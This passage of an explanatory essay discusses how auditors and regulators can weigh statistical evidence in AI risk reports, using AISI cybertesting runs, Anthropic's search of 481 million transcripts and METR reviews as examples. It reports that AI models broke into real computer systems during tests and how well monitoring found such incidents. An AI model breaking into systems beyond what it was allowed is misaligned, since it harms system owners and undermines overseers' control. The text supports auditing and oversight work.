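With counts from a defined test, an auditor can calculate the missing likelihoods. The 9 runs in 43 come from tests by Britain's AISI, with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off, as reported in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the runs were independent, this result is about 9 times as likely with a true rate of 21% as with 10%, and about 770 times as likely as with 5%. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 10% to 36%. A regulator who had decided beforehand to approve only systems with a rate below 1% could refuse approval on this evidence without a prior. But the figures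 apply only to this kind of test, with those safeguards off.

Large counts need more care. After its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious.

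Most of the 481 million transcripts may have given the model no chance to break into anything, so an auditor would want to compare the four incidents with the number of transcripts that did. The auditor would also ask how many incidents the search could have missed. The search found all four known cases, but a search that catches only half of incidents would do that about 6% of the time. The four incidents also happened in tests from the same outside supplier, so a search that recognised one might easily recognise the rest. Planting incidents of different kinds would test the search better.

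When a company reports a significance result, an auditor should check which hypothesis the company tested, whether it fixed the test in advance and how much power the test had. A regulator can also write the test into the rules, so that everyone knows beforehand what counts as passing. For example, it could require enough trials to reject a failure rate of 1% or more.

An auditor checking a capability threshold can repeat the measurements or question whether they measure the right thing. METR did the latter for Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that the model had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that they no longer showed the limits of its abilities. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers. Even if all 16 had agreed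 and had been a random sample of a large staff, the 95% upper bound on the share of employees who disagreed would be 17%. The bound also applies only to employees' opinions about the model, which could all be wrong.

METR later examined the same kind of risk in Anthropic's August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is more useful than one over the word "low", because the two organisations can compare their measurements against the same threshold.

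An auditor's work also depends on access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the November review, METR saw extensive non-public data and had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on anything Anthropic removed. That right matters for every kind of risk report, because a reader who learns that a company withheld some test results can at least be suspicious of a likelihood ratio or p-value calculated from the rest.
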